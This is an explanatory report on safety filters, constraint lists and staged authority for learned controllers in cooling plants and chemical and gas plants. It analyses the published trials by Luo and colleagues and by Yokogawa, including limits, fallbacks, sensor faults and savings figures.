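where ε sets the size of the first reduction and ρ describes how slowly the plant can correct a deviation. In their simulated pendulum, ε was 0.02, ρ was 0.99 and the plan had 20 steps. The formula reduces the limits by 38% at the last step. With the same values, a plan of 58 steps would have no room left at all. A longer plan can therefore make the filter more restrictive when the model is uncertain.

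In a simulation by Wabersich and Zeilinger, a learned controller had to swing a pendulum from hanging down to standing upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. With a predictive safety filter, the controller succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of simulated time, without breaking the limits it broke when running unfiltered. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and depends on an estimate of the model's error. Wabersich and Zeilinger ran many simulations to choose how much to tighten the limits.

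If a disturbance takes the plant outside its limits, there may be no safe plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the original filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem in which the plan may exceed the limits but incurs a penalty for doing so. This problem always has a solution, and its plans bring the plant back to states from which the original filter works. They demonstrate this in numerical examples.

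### Calculation time and a test on a motor

Predictive safety filters solve a planning problem at every step, which is feasible for a cooling controller that acts every five minutes but much harder for power electronics that act thousands of times a second. Barrier functions need less calculation during operation, but finding a valid one is difficult when a plant has many limits that affect each other.

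Wabersich and colleagues combine barrier functions with predictive safety filters by building the barrier function, h, from an invariant set, which engineers can compute in advance for plants with linear models. They scale the set until the current state lies on its edge, and define h as 1 minus the scale factor.

In the Simplex example, the invariant set ran from −10 to 10. At x = 8, the scale factor is 0.8 and h is 0.2. With s = 0.2, h must be at least 0.16 at the next step, so x may be at most 8.4. Since the plant would drift to 8.8 by itself, the filter requires an action of −0.4 or lower. The Simplex check would have accepted +1, which would have required full corrective effort at the next step.

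In a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the classical method had not found the largest invariant set after 24 hours. An approximate method found a slightly smaller set in about a second, and the filter then took 3.4 milliseconds per step on average.

Bosch also ran the filter on an electric motor drive, which allows 150 microseconds for each control step. The researchers solved the quadratic programme in advance for every possible situation and stored the answer as 127 regions, each with a simple formula. During operation, the software only had to find the right region and apply its formula, which took at most 28.04 microseconds. The filter intervened earlier and more smoothly with s = 0.2 than with s = 1.

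The test used real power equipment but not a learned controller. The filter received a sudden change in the requested voltages while the motor ran at a constant speed. The test did not cover recovery from outside the safe set, because the motor's own current control kept it inside. The experiment shows that the calculation is fast enough and that the tuning value works as intended, but not how the filter performs over months of unusual proposals.

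For plants and power grids, far fewer results come from hardware than from simulation. According to Su and colleagues, energy researchers rarely try safe reinforcement learning on real systems. They do so mostly in buildings, where the risk is low, and rely mainly on simulation for power grids.

### Filters that are themselves learned

For plants with many variables or no good model, researchers have begun to learn the safety filter as well as the controller, using neural networks. How much of the safety guarantee remains depends on what the neural network replaces.

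The safety guarantee is easiest to preserve when the network only approximates an existing exact filter. Wabersich and colleagues trained a network to approximate their barrier function for a simulated car. If the network's error never exceeds ε, the car may leave the safe set, but it returns to within some distance of it that depends on ε. To rely on this, engineers have to establish the largest error across the whole operating range, for example by checking a fine grid of states and limiting how sharply the network's output can change between them.

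Cirrincione and Fagiolini learn a Lyapunov function V for robot arms, and their filter changes the motor torques so that V keeps falling. They prove that the filter always has a solution if V falls fast enough by itself in states where the torques have no effect on it. The proof also requires a margin for errors in the learned model of the arm, equal to the size of the error times the steepness of V. They estimate that the steepness can reach about 600, so a model error of 0.01 could require a margin of 6 in the rate at which V falls.

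A neural network filter can also be trained entirely inside a learned model of the plant, as in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). The method treats the model as unreliable where the outputs of several networks differ, and the filter learns to avoid these areas as well as failures. As the controller collects more data, the unreliable areas shrink and the filter becomes less restrictive.

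In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, this reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. But Eisele and colleagues aim only for a high probability of safety over a limited time, because their model allows random disturbances of any size. That time depends on the discount factor used in training. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps on average, or a little over eight hours for a controller that acts every five minutes. Their filter protects the real plant only where the learned model is accurate.

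*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and Amazon, uses no plant model. One network learns from experience to estimate the worst harm that will follow an action if the system then behaves as safely as possible. A second network learns to make the smallest change to the action that keeps this estimate within the limit. Filtering an action then takes a single pass through a network, with no optimisation problem to solve.

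If no safe action exists, the same filter searches for the action with the least predicted harm. Ordinary projection has no solution in that case, as on the coldest mornings in the Pittsburgh simulation. In one test, a simulated humanoid robot that could not stay upright after a strong push learned to fall away from a person.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a robot with a safety filter respected the safety limit 99.95% of the time when walking near a protected area, and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. They prove that a perfect filter would lose no reward compared with the best safe controller, but state that the proof does not cover the network they use. They call the network's output a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate. They also ran the controller on a physical robot, but only as a demonstration.

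## Writing and revising the constraint list in two commercial buildings, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 DeepMind, Google and Trane ran a learned controller on the cooling plants of two commercial sites. Its safety layer consisted of a long list of limits, a model that predicted which actions would break them, and a way to return control to the conventional rules. This was mathematically simpler than a barrier function or a predictive safety filter, and it came with no proof of safety. The 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues is the most detailed public record of operators' limits on a learned plant controller, because it also describes what went wrong with the list and how people changed it.

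### Two plants and 83 limits

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a single complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The core algorithm resembled that of Google's 2018 data centre controller, but these plants had several chillers to coordinate, and their load changed with the number of people in the buildings.

At one of the sites the learned controller chose these 12 values:

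| Command | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature setpoints of chillers 1, 2 and 3 | 40 to 52°F each |
| Chillers running normally | 0 to 3 |
| Chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
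| Chilled water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled water pressure difference | 12.5 to 20 psi |

In free cooling, the plant uses cold weather to chill the water without running the compressors.

Within these ranges, the controller had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 state constraints. It could never break an action constraint, but Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of the state constraints. Many limits moved with conditions. One of the state constraints had this form:

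t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o − l₂))))

t is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either live readings or values that the facility manager picked and could change. The inner part is a sloping line with a floor and a ceiling. Suppose o is the outdoor temperature, and the line falls from 49°F when it is 60°F outside to 44°F when it is 85°F outside. At 70°F outside the line gives 47°F, so the limit is 50°F, unless the manager has set h₃ lower.

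Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit. Listing every limit in advance, in a form software could check, was much harder, and the managers had never needed to do it before.

### From millions of combinations to one action

The controller had one minute to choose its commands at each five-minute step. With four values for each temperature, flow and pressure, the table above allows about 7 million combinations. The software therefore built its candidates one command at a time and dropped any value that broke an action constraint before moving on to the next. This left about 100,000 candidates. If there were more, the software kept a random selection of about that size. Most candidate values were close to the current setting, with a few further away for larger corrections.

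For the state constraints, ten neural networks predicted the highest value that each constrained reading would reach in the next 15 minutes, or the lowest value if the limit was a minimum. They also predicted the average power. The networks shared one design but started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order. The software kept a candidate only if

μ + α·σ ≤ limit

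where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α was set to 1. Take a limit of 45°F. If the networks predict 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the software discards the candidate. A candidate with a prediction of 44.8°F and a standard deviation of 0.1°F has a sum of 44.9°F and stays, although its predicted temperature is higher.

The software used the same spread to choose among the remaining candidates, normally adding it to the predicted energy use but subtracting it when exploring. Suppose one candidate was predicted to use 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10, and another 480 kW with a standard deviation of 40. Normally the software compared 510 with 520 and chose the first. In the 5% of steps reserved for exploration, it compared 490 with 440 and picked at random, with the second candidate more likely to be picked. Exploration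 used only candidates that had passed the filter, so it risked higher energy use but, as far as the model could predict, not breaking a limit.

### What a margin of one standard deviation is worth

If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed the filter would break its limit about 16% of the time. Setting α to 2 would reduce that to about 2%. But σ measures how much the ten networks disagree, not their actual error.

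In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) compared the disagreement among five predictors in a learned model of a four-legged robot with their actual error. Disagreement ranked the predictions well by error, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. Part of the cause was specific to that model, whose predictors shared most of one network and started each new step from their average prediction. Luo and colleagues used ten separate networks that predicted the whole 15 minutes at once, so their estimates were probably better. Still, Singh found errors larger than the spread implied even one step ahead, and Luo and colleagues give no coverage figure for their plants.

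Even the ranking can fail for unfamiliar actions. In one family of prediction models tested in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error in situations like those the usual policy produced, but only 0.027, or almost no relationship, when actions were random. An energy-saving controller looks for actions that the old rules never took, and the margin may be least reliable for those actions.

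Searching through many candidates adds to the risk. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 candidates would push the water above 45°F, and the filter wrongly passes 1% of them, or 20. The controller picks the candidate that uses the least power of those it can find. Warmer chilled water needs less compressor power, so those 20 are likely to be among the lowest. The chance that the executed action is unsafe can therefore be far higher than 1%.

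Engineers can instead base the margin on measured prediction errors. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that makes the margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of past errors. If 95% of 15-minute predictions had been wrong by less than 0.7°F, a margin chosen to cover 95% of errors would be 0.7°F however well the networks agreed, and both candidates in the 45°F example would fail. In a stress test on a simulated house, such margins removed all temperature violations for two learned controllers and 99.4% of them for a controller that planned online.

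As with a predictive safety filter, the margins grow with the length of the prediction, and Xu and colleagues found that longer predictions made it harder to leave any temperatures allowed. The coverage guarantee also depends on future errors resembling past ones, which is doubtful for a controller like the one in the two buildings, which retrained every day and kept changing its behaviour.

### When the predictions ignored the action

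The filter is useless if the predictions do not depend on the action. Luo and colleagues ran into this problem because their historical data, less than a year of it, came from conventional rules that often chose the same action throughout. The networks could predict well from the weather and the load alone, and early versions ignored the action. Such a model predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter either keeps all 100,000 or discards them all. The spread between the ten networks' predictions does not reveal the problem, because all ten can learn to ignore the action.

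Ordinary error scores did not reveal this, so the team wrote tests of cause and effect. Engineers knew, for instance, that two chillers used more energy than one when the load was around 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. Each test changed one command in a recorded situation and compared the predicted effect with the known one. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and used the average score as the main criterion for deploying a new model. The published examples concern energy, but a safety filter needs the same check on its temperature and flow predictions.

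The team also cut the inputs from 176 available readings to 50, and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. Some relationships were still missing from the model, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps on energy use. The team then trained only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although there was roughly ten times as much data from the conventional rules. Lazic and colleagues had run into the same problem with PID data on Google's server floor.

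### Who could take control away

By default, the conventional rules ran each plant. The learned controller sent its proposed actions to the building management system, which ignored them until an operator turned a switch. After that, the building management system applied its own checks, and control returned automatically to the conventional rules after a violation beyond the tolerable amount. Control also returned if the learned controller produced no action, because of a software bug or because no candidate had passed the filter. The development team or Trane could also switch the learned controller off if they were uncomfortable with what it proposed. After any of these exits, Trane had to restart it by hand.

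The limit thus sat between two other thresholds. With a limit of 45°F and a spread of 0.6°F, the filter rejected anything predicted above 44.4°F. If the tolerable violation was 1°F, the automatic exit came at a measured 46°F, which, as in Google's data centres, was only after a violation.

Bad sensor data could make both thresholds ineffective. Luo and colleagues found sensors that stuck, jumped, or reported in different units from the constants in the constraint list. For example, if the list sets an upper limit of 45°F but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 50°F reads as 10 and the limit never takes effect. Software caught many of these faults and filled short gaps with recent readings. Staff found others only by watching the controller closely or noticing that the plant's own controls had disconnected it.

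### Limits that left nothing to choose

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes returning to the conventional rules as a fallback for when no safe action remains. In the two buildings, when the list allowed no action, it was often because its constraints contradicted each other.

Suppose one constraint requires 1,000 gallons of condenser water a minute for each running chiller, and a manager has capped the total at 2,800 to spare an old pump. The plant can run two chillers within both limits. On a hot day, when the load calls for a third, it needs 3,000 gallons, and every possible action breaks one limit or the other. Each limit looks reasonable alone, so nobody notices the conflict until then. When the real controller produced no action, Luo and colleagues traced the conflicting constraints and worked out with Trane which ones the plant needed.

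Uncertainty can also leave no allowed candidates. Suppose the coldest water the plant can supply on a humid afternoon is 44.3°F, and the networks disagree by 0.8°F about every candidate. With that disagreement added as a margin, no candidate meets a 45°F limit. The constraint list may be correct in this case, and handing the plant to the conventional rules is the right outcome. A team used to fixing contradictions in the list could easily loosen a correct limit, so it matters whether the candidates failed on the prediction alone or only after the margin was added.

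Some limits were too tight but did not stop the controller, which made them harder to notice than limits that left it no allowed action. The team found them by regularly comparing the learned controller's choices with those of the conventional rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have taken if the constraint list had allowed it. Luo and colleagues then worked with Trane to relax the limit.

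That is reasonable evidence that a limit was too strict, since the plant had already run that way, though only in the conditions where the old rules called for it. For example, the old rules might supply 48°F water on dry October days, when the list allows at most 46°F. If the team raises the limit to 48°F for the whole year, the learned controller can also supply 48°F water on a humid July day, when the coils need colder water to dry the air. A controller that minimises energy will run at the new limit whenever that saves energy, perhaps for hours each day, whereas the old rules reached it only occasionally. Tying the relaxed limit to the weather, as the sloping formula does, would keep it closer to the evidence.

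The comparison can reveal a limit that is too tight, because the old rules cross it, but not one that is missing or too loose, because the old rules may never have gone near the dangerous region. The building management system's own checks, the people watching, and the interlocks underneath had to catch those errors.

### Decisions moved into fixed rules

The learned controller did not make the decision in the table about when to turn chillers on and off. To protect the machines, the list allowed this no more than once every two hours, and the networks' predictions covered only 15 minutes, which was too short to evaluate the decision.

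A plant with two 800-ton chillers might have a load of 700 tons at one o'clock, rising by 100 tons an hour. One chiller can carry that load, and a 15-minute prediction shows a load of 725 tons. But if the second chiller stops at one o'clock and has to stay off until three, the load passes 800 tons at two o'clock and reaches 900 by the time that chiller can restart. A two-hour prediction would have to account for the effect of 24 successive actions, along with the weather and the occupancy.

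Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on expert knowledge of what was safe and on analysis of past data. The rules set the number first, and the learned controller then chose the remaining commands to suit that number. They left the order in which chillers start out of the system, since it could change only every few weeks. The learned controller still decided when to switch between normal and free cooling.

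The hand-written rules chose the number of chillers, which was a large part of the job. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a simulated plant built as follow-on work, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) call this the most important decision in a cooling plant because chillers use the most power. The rules also complicate the savings figures. They were part of the new system, so if they chose the number of chillers better than Trane's old rules did, some of the saving credited to learning came from a few lines of conventional logic.

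### The 47°F setpoint

One limit at these sites required the chilled water supply to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor on the common pipe. Each chiller also had a sensor at its outlet, which it used to meet its setpoint. The two sensors should have read about the same, but one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a pipe reading of 43°F. The learned controller inferred this offset from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45°F.

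Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements their controller discovered. Whether it was an improvement depends on which sensor was wrong, and a difference between two sensors' readings doesn't show which one.

| Chiller setpoint | Reading on the pipe | True temperature if the chiller sensor is 2°F too high | True temperature if the pipe sensor is 2°F too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 43°F | 43°F | 45°F |
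| 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | 47°F |

In the third column, the old setpoint wasted energy by making the water 2°F colder than necessary, and the controller's new setpoint met the limit exactly. In the last column, the old setpoint was already at the limit, so the new one violated it by 2°F, although every check passed. The readings are identical in both cases, so no amount of training on them could enable the controller to distinguish the two.

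Which temperature to limit also depends on the limit's purpose. If the purpose is to keep the building cool and dry, the limit should apply to the temperature in the common pipe, and an accurate sensor there is enough. If it is to protect the chiller, the limit should apply to the temperature at the chiller's own outlet. An action constraint that capped the setpoint at 45°F would have blocked the change in both cases, wasting energy in one and preventing a violation in the other.

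A controller that operates right at a limit also turns later sensor faults into real temperature changes. If the pipe sensor drifts another degree low, the learned controller can raise the setpoint by a degree and the reading will still be within the limit. Fixed rules that hold the chiller at 44°F don't use the pipe sensor, so its drift doesn't affect the water temperature.

Repairs can also cause problems. Luo and colleagues show data from a plant where the readings jumped after staff recalibrated the chiller sensors. If recalibration removes a 2°F offset, a setpoint of 47°F that had produced water 2°F off target suddenly produces water at 47°F. The networks retrained daily, but a day adds fewer than 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 from the previous month, so their predictions could reflect the old offset for some time. Until then, the automatic exit would have to catch any resulting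 violation.

A simple safeguard would be an alarm that goes off when the two sensors disagree while only one chiller is running. Luo and colleagues plotted this comparison to show the drift. The alarm would need some tolerance because the sensors sit in slightly different places, and someone would have to use a third thermometer to find out which sensor was wrong before the controller could use the difference.

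### The alternating-day trials

Each trial lasted about three months. The learned controller and Trane's conventional rules ran on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the paper introduces the buildings.

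The conventional rules were a fair baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the plants for the project. Savings over a typical neglected plant might be larger. The project's savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment runs near its maximum and the controller has few options.

Alternating controllers by day is much better than comparing one year with the next. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*, from the University of California, Berkeley, tested a similar method that picks each day's controller at random, using energy data from 639 buildings and a simulated change of setpoint. Savings estimates were more accurate than with a before-and-after comparison, with a median improvement of 74%. But the method typically needed 36 weeks, and each of these trials had about 13, between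 seasons, so they are weak evidence for an annual figure.

The savings also grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues suggest more training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. Looser limits may also have contributed, because the team relaxed constraints on actions that the controller would otherwise have chosen. As with Google's data centres, nobody published a record of how wide the limits were each week, so how much loosening them contributed is unknown.

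For one site, the paper also compares how well each controller kept to the state constraints. The learned controller met them most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the conventional rules, even though it checked every action against the list and the conventional rules did not use the list. A likely reason is that saving energy kept pushing the learned controller towards the limits, where small prediction errors cause violations. Both controllers broke some limits that Luo and colleagues then judged too tight and corrected with Trane. The rates also do not measure how far each controller exceeded a limit. Two controllers that each exceed 45°F for 3% of the time are not equally safe if one reaches 45.2°F and the other 48°F.

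There are no published figures for how often the building management system changed an action, how often the candidate set was empty, or how many hours the learned controller was switched off. These figures would show how much the system relied on each part of the safety layer. If the controller was switched off mainly during difficult hours, that would also affect how to interpret the savings.

Luo and colleagues describe eight measures they took against problems in the field, including the causal tests, the chiller rules and the revision of the list, but they could not test any of them separately. Sensors drifted, heat exchangers fouled, and engineers repeatedly changed the software that carried out the commands during the trials, so each comparison would have needed months. At three months each, all eight would take two years. Testing the measures that kept the plant within its limits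 would also mean cooling an occupied building without them, and one of the buildings had a clinic inside.

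## Step-by-step authority in chemical and gas plants, 2020 to 2026

On 17 January 2022, a learned controller took over two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. For about six months before that, it had only made recommendations, and operators had entered the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when that part of the business became ENEOS Materials. The controller was still in use in 2026, and its supplier, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, has since installed several learned controllers at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

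Most of the public figures for both plants come from Yokogawa and its customers. The companies have not published the limits they set for the controllers, and no count of operator interventions is available.

### Two valves that needed constant attention

Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the other substances in the mixture, so the column has to run steadily to separate them. Steam and waste heat from other processes heat the column, and operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible because steam costs money. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain and temperature changes also affect the column, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Operators also had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because changes in level can spoil the product.

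Staff had tried to automate the column's two valves with advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to adjust the setpoints of PID loops. It did not work well enough, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company chose the column for this reason. In a talk reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, Sakura said the company did not want to replace automatic control where it already worked.

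The choice also made it easier for operators to take back control, because the fallback was manual operation, which they practised every day. But the learned controller would set the valve positions directly, so no local loop would correct a bad command before the controller sent the next one.

### Training and engineering review

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column, and the controller learned in it by trial and error. The learning algorithm, FKDPP, came from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. They had tried it in 2019 on a training rig in which water flows through three tanks and a device randomly disturbs the flow (Yokogawa, 2022).

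Engineers then checked the controller against past operating data to see whether its control was stable and how it responded to problems. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they sent it back for more training.

Past data can show what the controller would have proposed during an old disturbance, but not how the column would have responded to that proposal. If operators opened a valve to 60% and the controller would have chosen 50%, the data recorded afterwards show only the column's response to 60%. Only the simulator or the plant can show the effect of 50%.

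### Six months of recommendations

In the next stage, the controller calculated valve settings from live data, and an operator decided whether to use each one. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes described this arrangement in *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). Software limited the controller's output to a range that matched the equipment's safe operating specifications, and operators judged from experience whether a setting within that range was appropriate.

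Google's operators had found a similar arrangement too much work. It was easier in Yokkaichi because operators were already adjusting the valves every 15 minutes. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which subsidised the project, expected automation to save about 70 person-days of work a year, according to its casebook on new safety technology, *スマート保安事例集*. With eight-hour days, that is 560 hours, or just under a minute for each 15-minute interval. Checking a recommendation probably took about as long as choosing a setting.

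Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the controller. The team also asked whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the recommendations. Because the column responded to the settings operators entered, this stage tested the controller on real equipment in a way that shadow mode cannot.

But it tested only the recommendations that operators accepted. Six months contain about 17,500 intervals of 15 minutes, so if operators had rejected 1% of the recommendations, the plant would never have run with about 175 of the recommended settings. Under direct control, the same controller would apply about one such setting a day, most likely when conditions were unusual. The rejection rate would have been one of the most useful results of this stage, but the companies have not published it.

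### Protection under direct control

| Stage | Who set the valves | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Learned controller, in simulation | No connection to the plant |
| Engineering review | Operators | Engineers checked the controller's behaviour |
| Recommendations | Operators, using settings they accepted | Limited output range, operators' approval, existing alarms and interlocks |
| Direct control | Learned controller | Rule-based limits, existing alarms, interlocks and shutdown system, operators' right to stop it |

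Under direct control, operators no longer approved each setting, but "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", as Sakura put it. The plant's conventional protection stayed in place, and the companies also planned how staff would respond if the learned controller malfunctioned.

The Liaison Council's March 2021 assessment covers only the design in which an operator decides. Neither it nor the later accounts describe a check that predicts the column's behaviour, like the one Luo and colleagues used in buildings. If the rule-based limits only restrict valve positions, they are action constraints and cannot by themselves keep the level within bounds.

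For example, suppose the bottom of a column can hold 10 cubic metres and is half full. Liquid flows in at 20 cubic metres an hour, and the limits allow the controller to set the outflow between 18 and 22. At 22, the level falls by 5 percentage points every 15 minutes and the column is empty after two and a half hours, although the valve has never left its permitted range. An alarm, an interlock or an operator would have to stop this.

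The companies have published only an operating range for the level. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff said that the controller keeps the level within 5% above or below the target and that they would like to reduce this to about 2%, mainly because a steadier level would reduce the operators' workload. This range is not a safety limit, and the companies have not disclosed the levels that set off alarms or trips.

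### Operators who phoned before stopping the controller

Operators could stop the learned controller and return to conventional operation. During the first 35 days, several phoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they could do so. The staff member told Yokogawa that the operators were nervous because the controller moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Control Global reports no manual takeover during those 35 days, so none of the calls seems to have led to a stop. The operators may have been worried about a controller that was working well. But the calls also suggest that some of them did not feel free to stop it on their own judgement, even though they had the right to. Asking permission takes time, and stopping the controller would have ended a run the companies hoped would set a record. The number of takeovers depends on both how willing operators are to intervene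 and how well the controller performs.

In the same interviews, staff said operators had since become comfortable with the controller, and one described its reliability as 100%. Too much confidence is also a risk, because an operator who expects no mistakes has less reason to watch for them.

### From 35 days to four years

The first run lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators would otherwise have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times. All the product met its specification, and Yokogawa reported that "basically" no human intervention was necessary.

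A 35-day run without failures is weak evidence about rare failures. If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT), which falls to about 5% when λ = 3/T. For T = 35, this rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one failure every 12 days.

The controller resumed after a scheduled shutdown and continued for almost a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and the composition of the feed changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, with regular shutdowns and, according to Sakura, no model-related problems. By the same formula, four years without a failure would rule out failure rates above about one every 16 months. But Sakura's description does not show how often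 a faulty sensor, a lost connection or maintenance took the controller out of service.

At least two versions of the controller also ran during the four years. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after staff modified the plant during the shutdown. In the later interviews, it said that a new, more stable version had started in April 2022. Both statements can be true if the old version would have worked but Yokogawa chose to improve it. The new version started less than ten weeks after the 35-day run, so operators could not have spent another six months approving its recommendations first. Yokogawa has not described how it checked the new version before giving it direct control.

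Staff said they can go back to the current version if a future one does not work. Unlike a Simplex fallback, the current version has no published proof or calculated recoverable region.

Manual operation remains available too, but operators now get less practice at it. Kansai Electric, a power company in the same subsidy programme, expressed concern in METI's casebook that staff would lose technical skill as more routine work became automatic, while its response to accidents still depended on veterans' knowledge. The company therefore began adding notes on the key points of each task to its new manuals. A plant that relies on manual control as its fallback could also schedule regular periods of manual operation, though this would give up some of the steam saving.

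### What the 40% steam saving measures

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut would save 1.6 tonnes an hour, or 16% of the total.

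The companies have not explained how they allowed for differences in weather, feed or the supply of waste heat. More waste heat would reduce the need for steam under any controller. Alternating daily between the learned controller and manual control, as in the trials of Luo and colleagues, would have made these differences much less important. The baseline also matters, because Yokogawa compared its controller with people adjusting valves by hand, not with well-tuned automatic rules.

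A saving of this size could still be real. Operators who can attend to the valves only every 15 minutes may use extra steam to keep a margin, and a controller that adjusts both valves together may need less. But the published figures do not show how much of the saving came from better coordination and how much from running closer to a limit.

Staff also want to use a learned controller in the polymerisation plant, where butadiene becomes rubber, but they expect this to be harder. Polymerisation releases heat, and a hotter mixture reacts faster. A handover to an operator can therefore come too late, even if the equipment has not yet reached a limit. The safety layer would have to account for the remaining cooling capacity as well as the current temperature.

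### Several controllers at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers were running part of the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. A solution of chemicals called amines absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Using less amine or less steam saves money but can leave more acid gas in the treated gas.

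Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process, until they controlled the core of the unit. It also connected them to the plant's existing control system so they could use its safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact. None of these accounts mentions a period in which operators approved each command, as they had in Yokkaichi.

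Introducing the controllers in phases makes it easier to find the cause of a problem, because fewer things change at once. Phasing also matters because two controllers can each make a change that is safe alone but unsafe in combination. Suppose the treated gas may contain at most 4 parts per million of hydrogen sulphide and now contains 2. One controller reduces the amine flow and another reduces the steam. Either change alone would raise the concentration by half, to 3, but if the effects multiply, both together would raise it to 4.5, above the limit. Separate limits on each controller would not prevent this. Yokogawa describes the controllers as coordinated but does not say whether a common safety layer checks their combined commands.

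Early results showed 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, and a significant decrease in manual intervention. Yokogawa does not quantify that decrease or separate the routine adjustments that operators no longer had to make from the occasions when they overrode a learned controller. Fewer routine adjustments are a benefit of automation, while data on overrides would be evidence about safety.

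At the time of the announcement, Yokogawa and Aramco were still conducting a detailed evaluation. In 2026, Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* gave the same figures and described the evaluation as still under way. No final results are public. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (late November 2026) describes Aramco's general policy as letting AI agents act autonomously within guardrails that include a human in the loop. That person could approve each action or only watch and be able to intervene, and the two arrangements offer very different protection.

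### Other plants

The Liaison Council's 2021 summary also covers a system from the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks that sends its output straight to the plant. The system limits this output to a safe range and warns when the plant is operating outside the conditions in the training data. The designers set a target for how often it may mistake unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones. This mistake is more dangerous than a false warning because nobody is alerted. A false warning only wastes time, although operators may start to ignore warnings if there are too many.

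The summary does not specify what happens after a warning. If the system automatically returned control to the operators, the warning would be part of the safety layer. If it only displayed a message, it would be an alarm, which HSE associates with a chance of human error.

At a refinery owned by Big West, a learned controller from Imubit runs a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter substances from heavier ones. According to PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025), it controls the heat supplied to the column and the temperature of the liquid returning to it, partly to prevent flooding, in which liquid builds up in the column and stops it separating properly. Senior operators checked the model's predictions before the controller went into use. This check differs from the one in Yokkaichi, because a model can predict the effects of ordinary actions well and still be wrong about an unusual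 action that the controller chooses.

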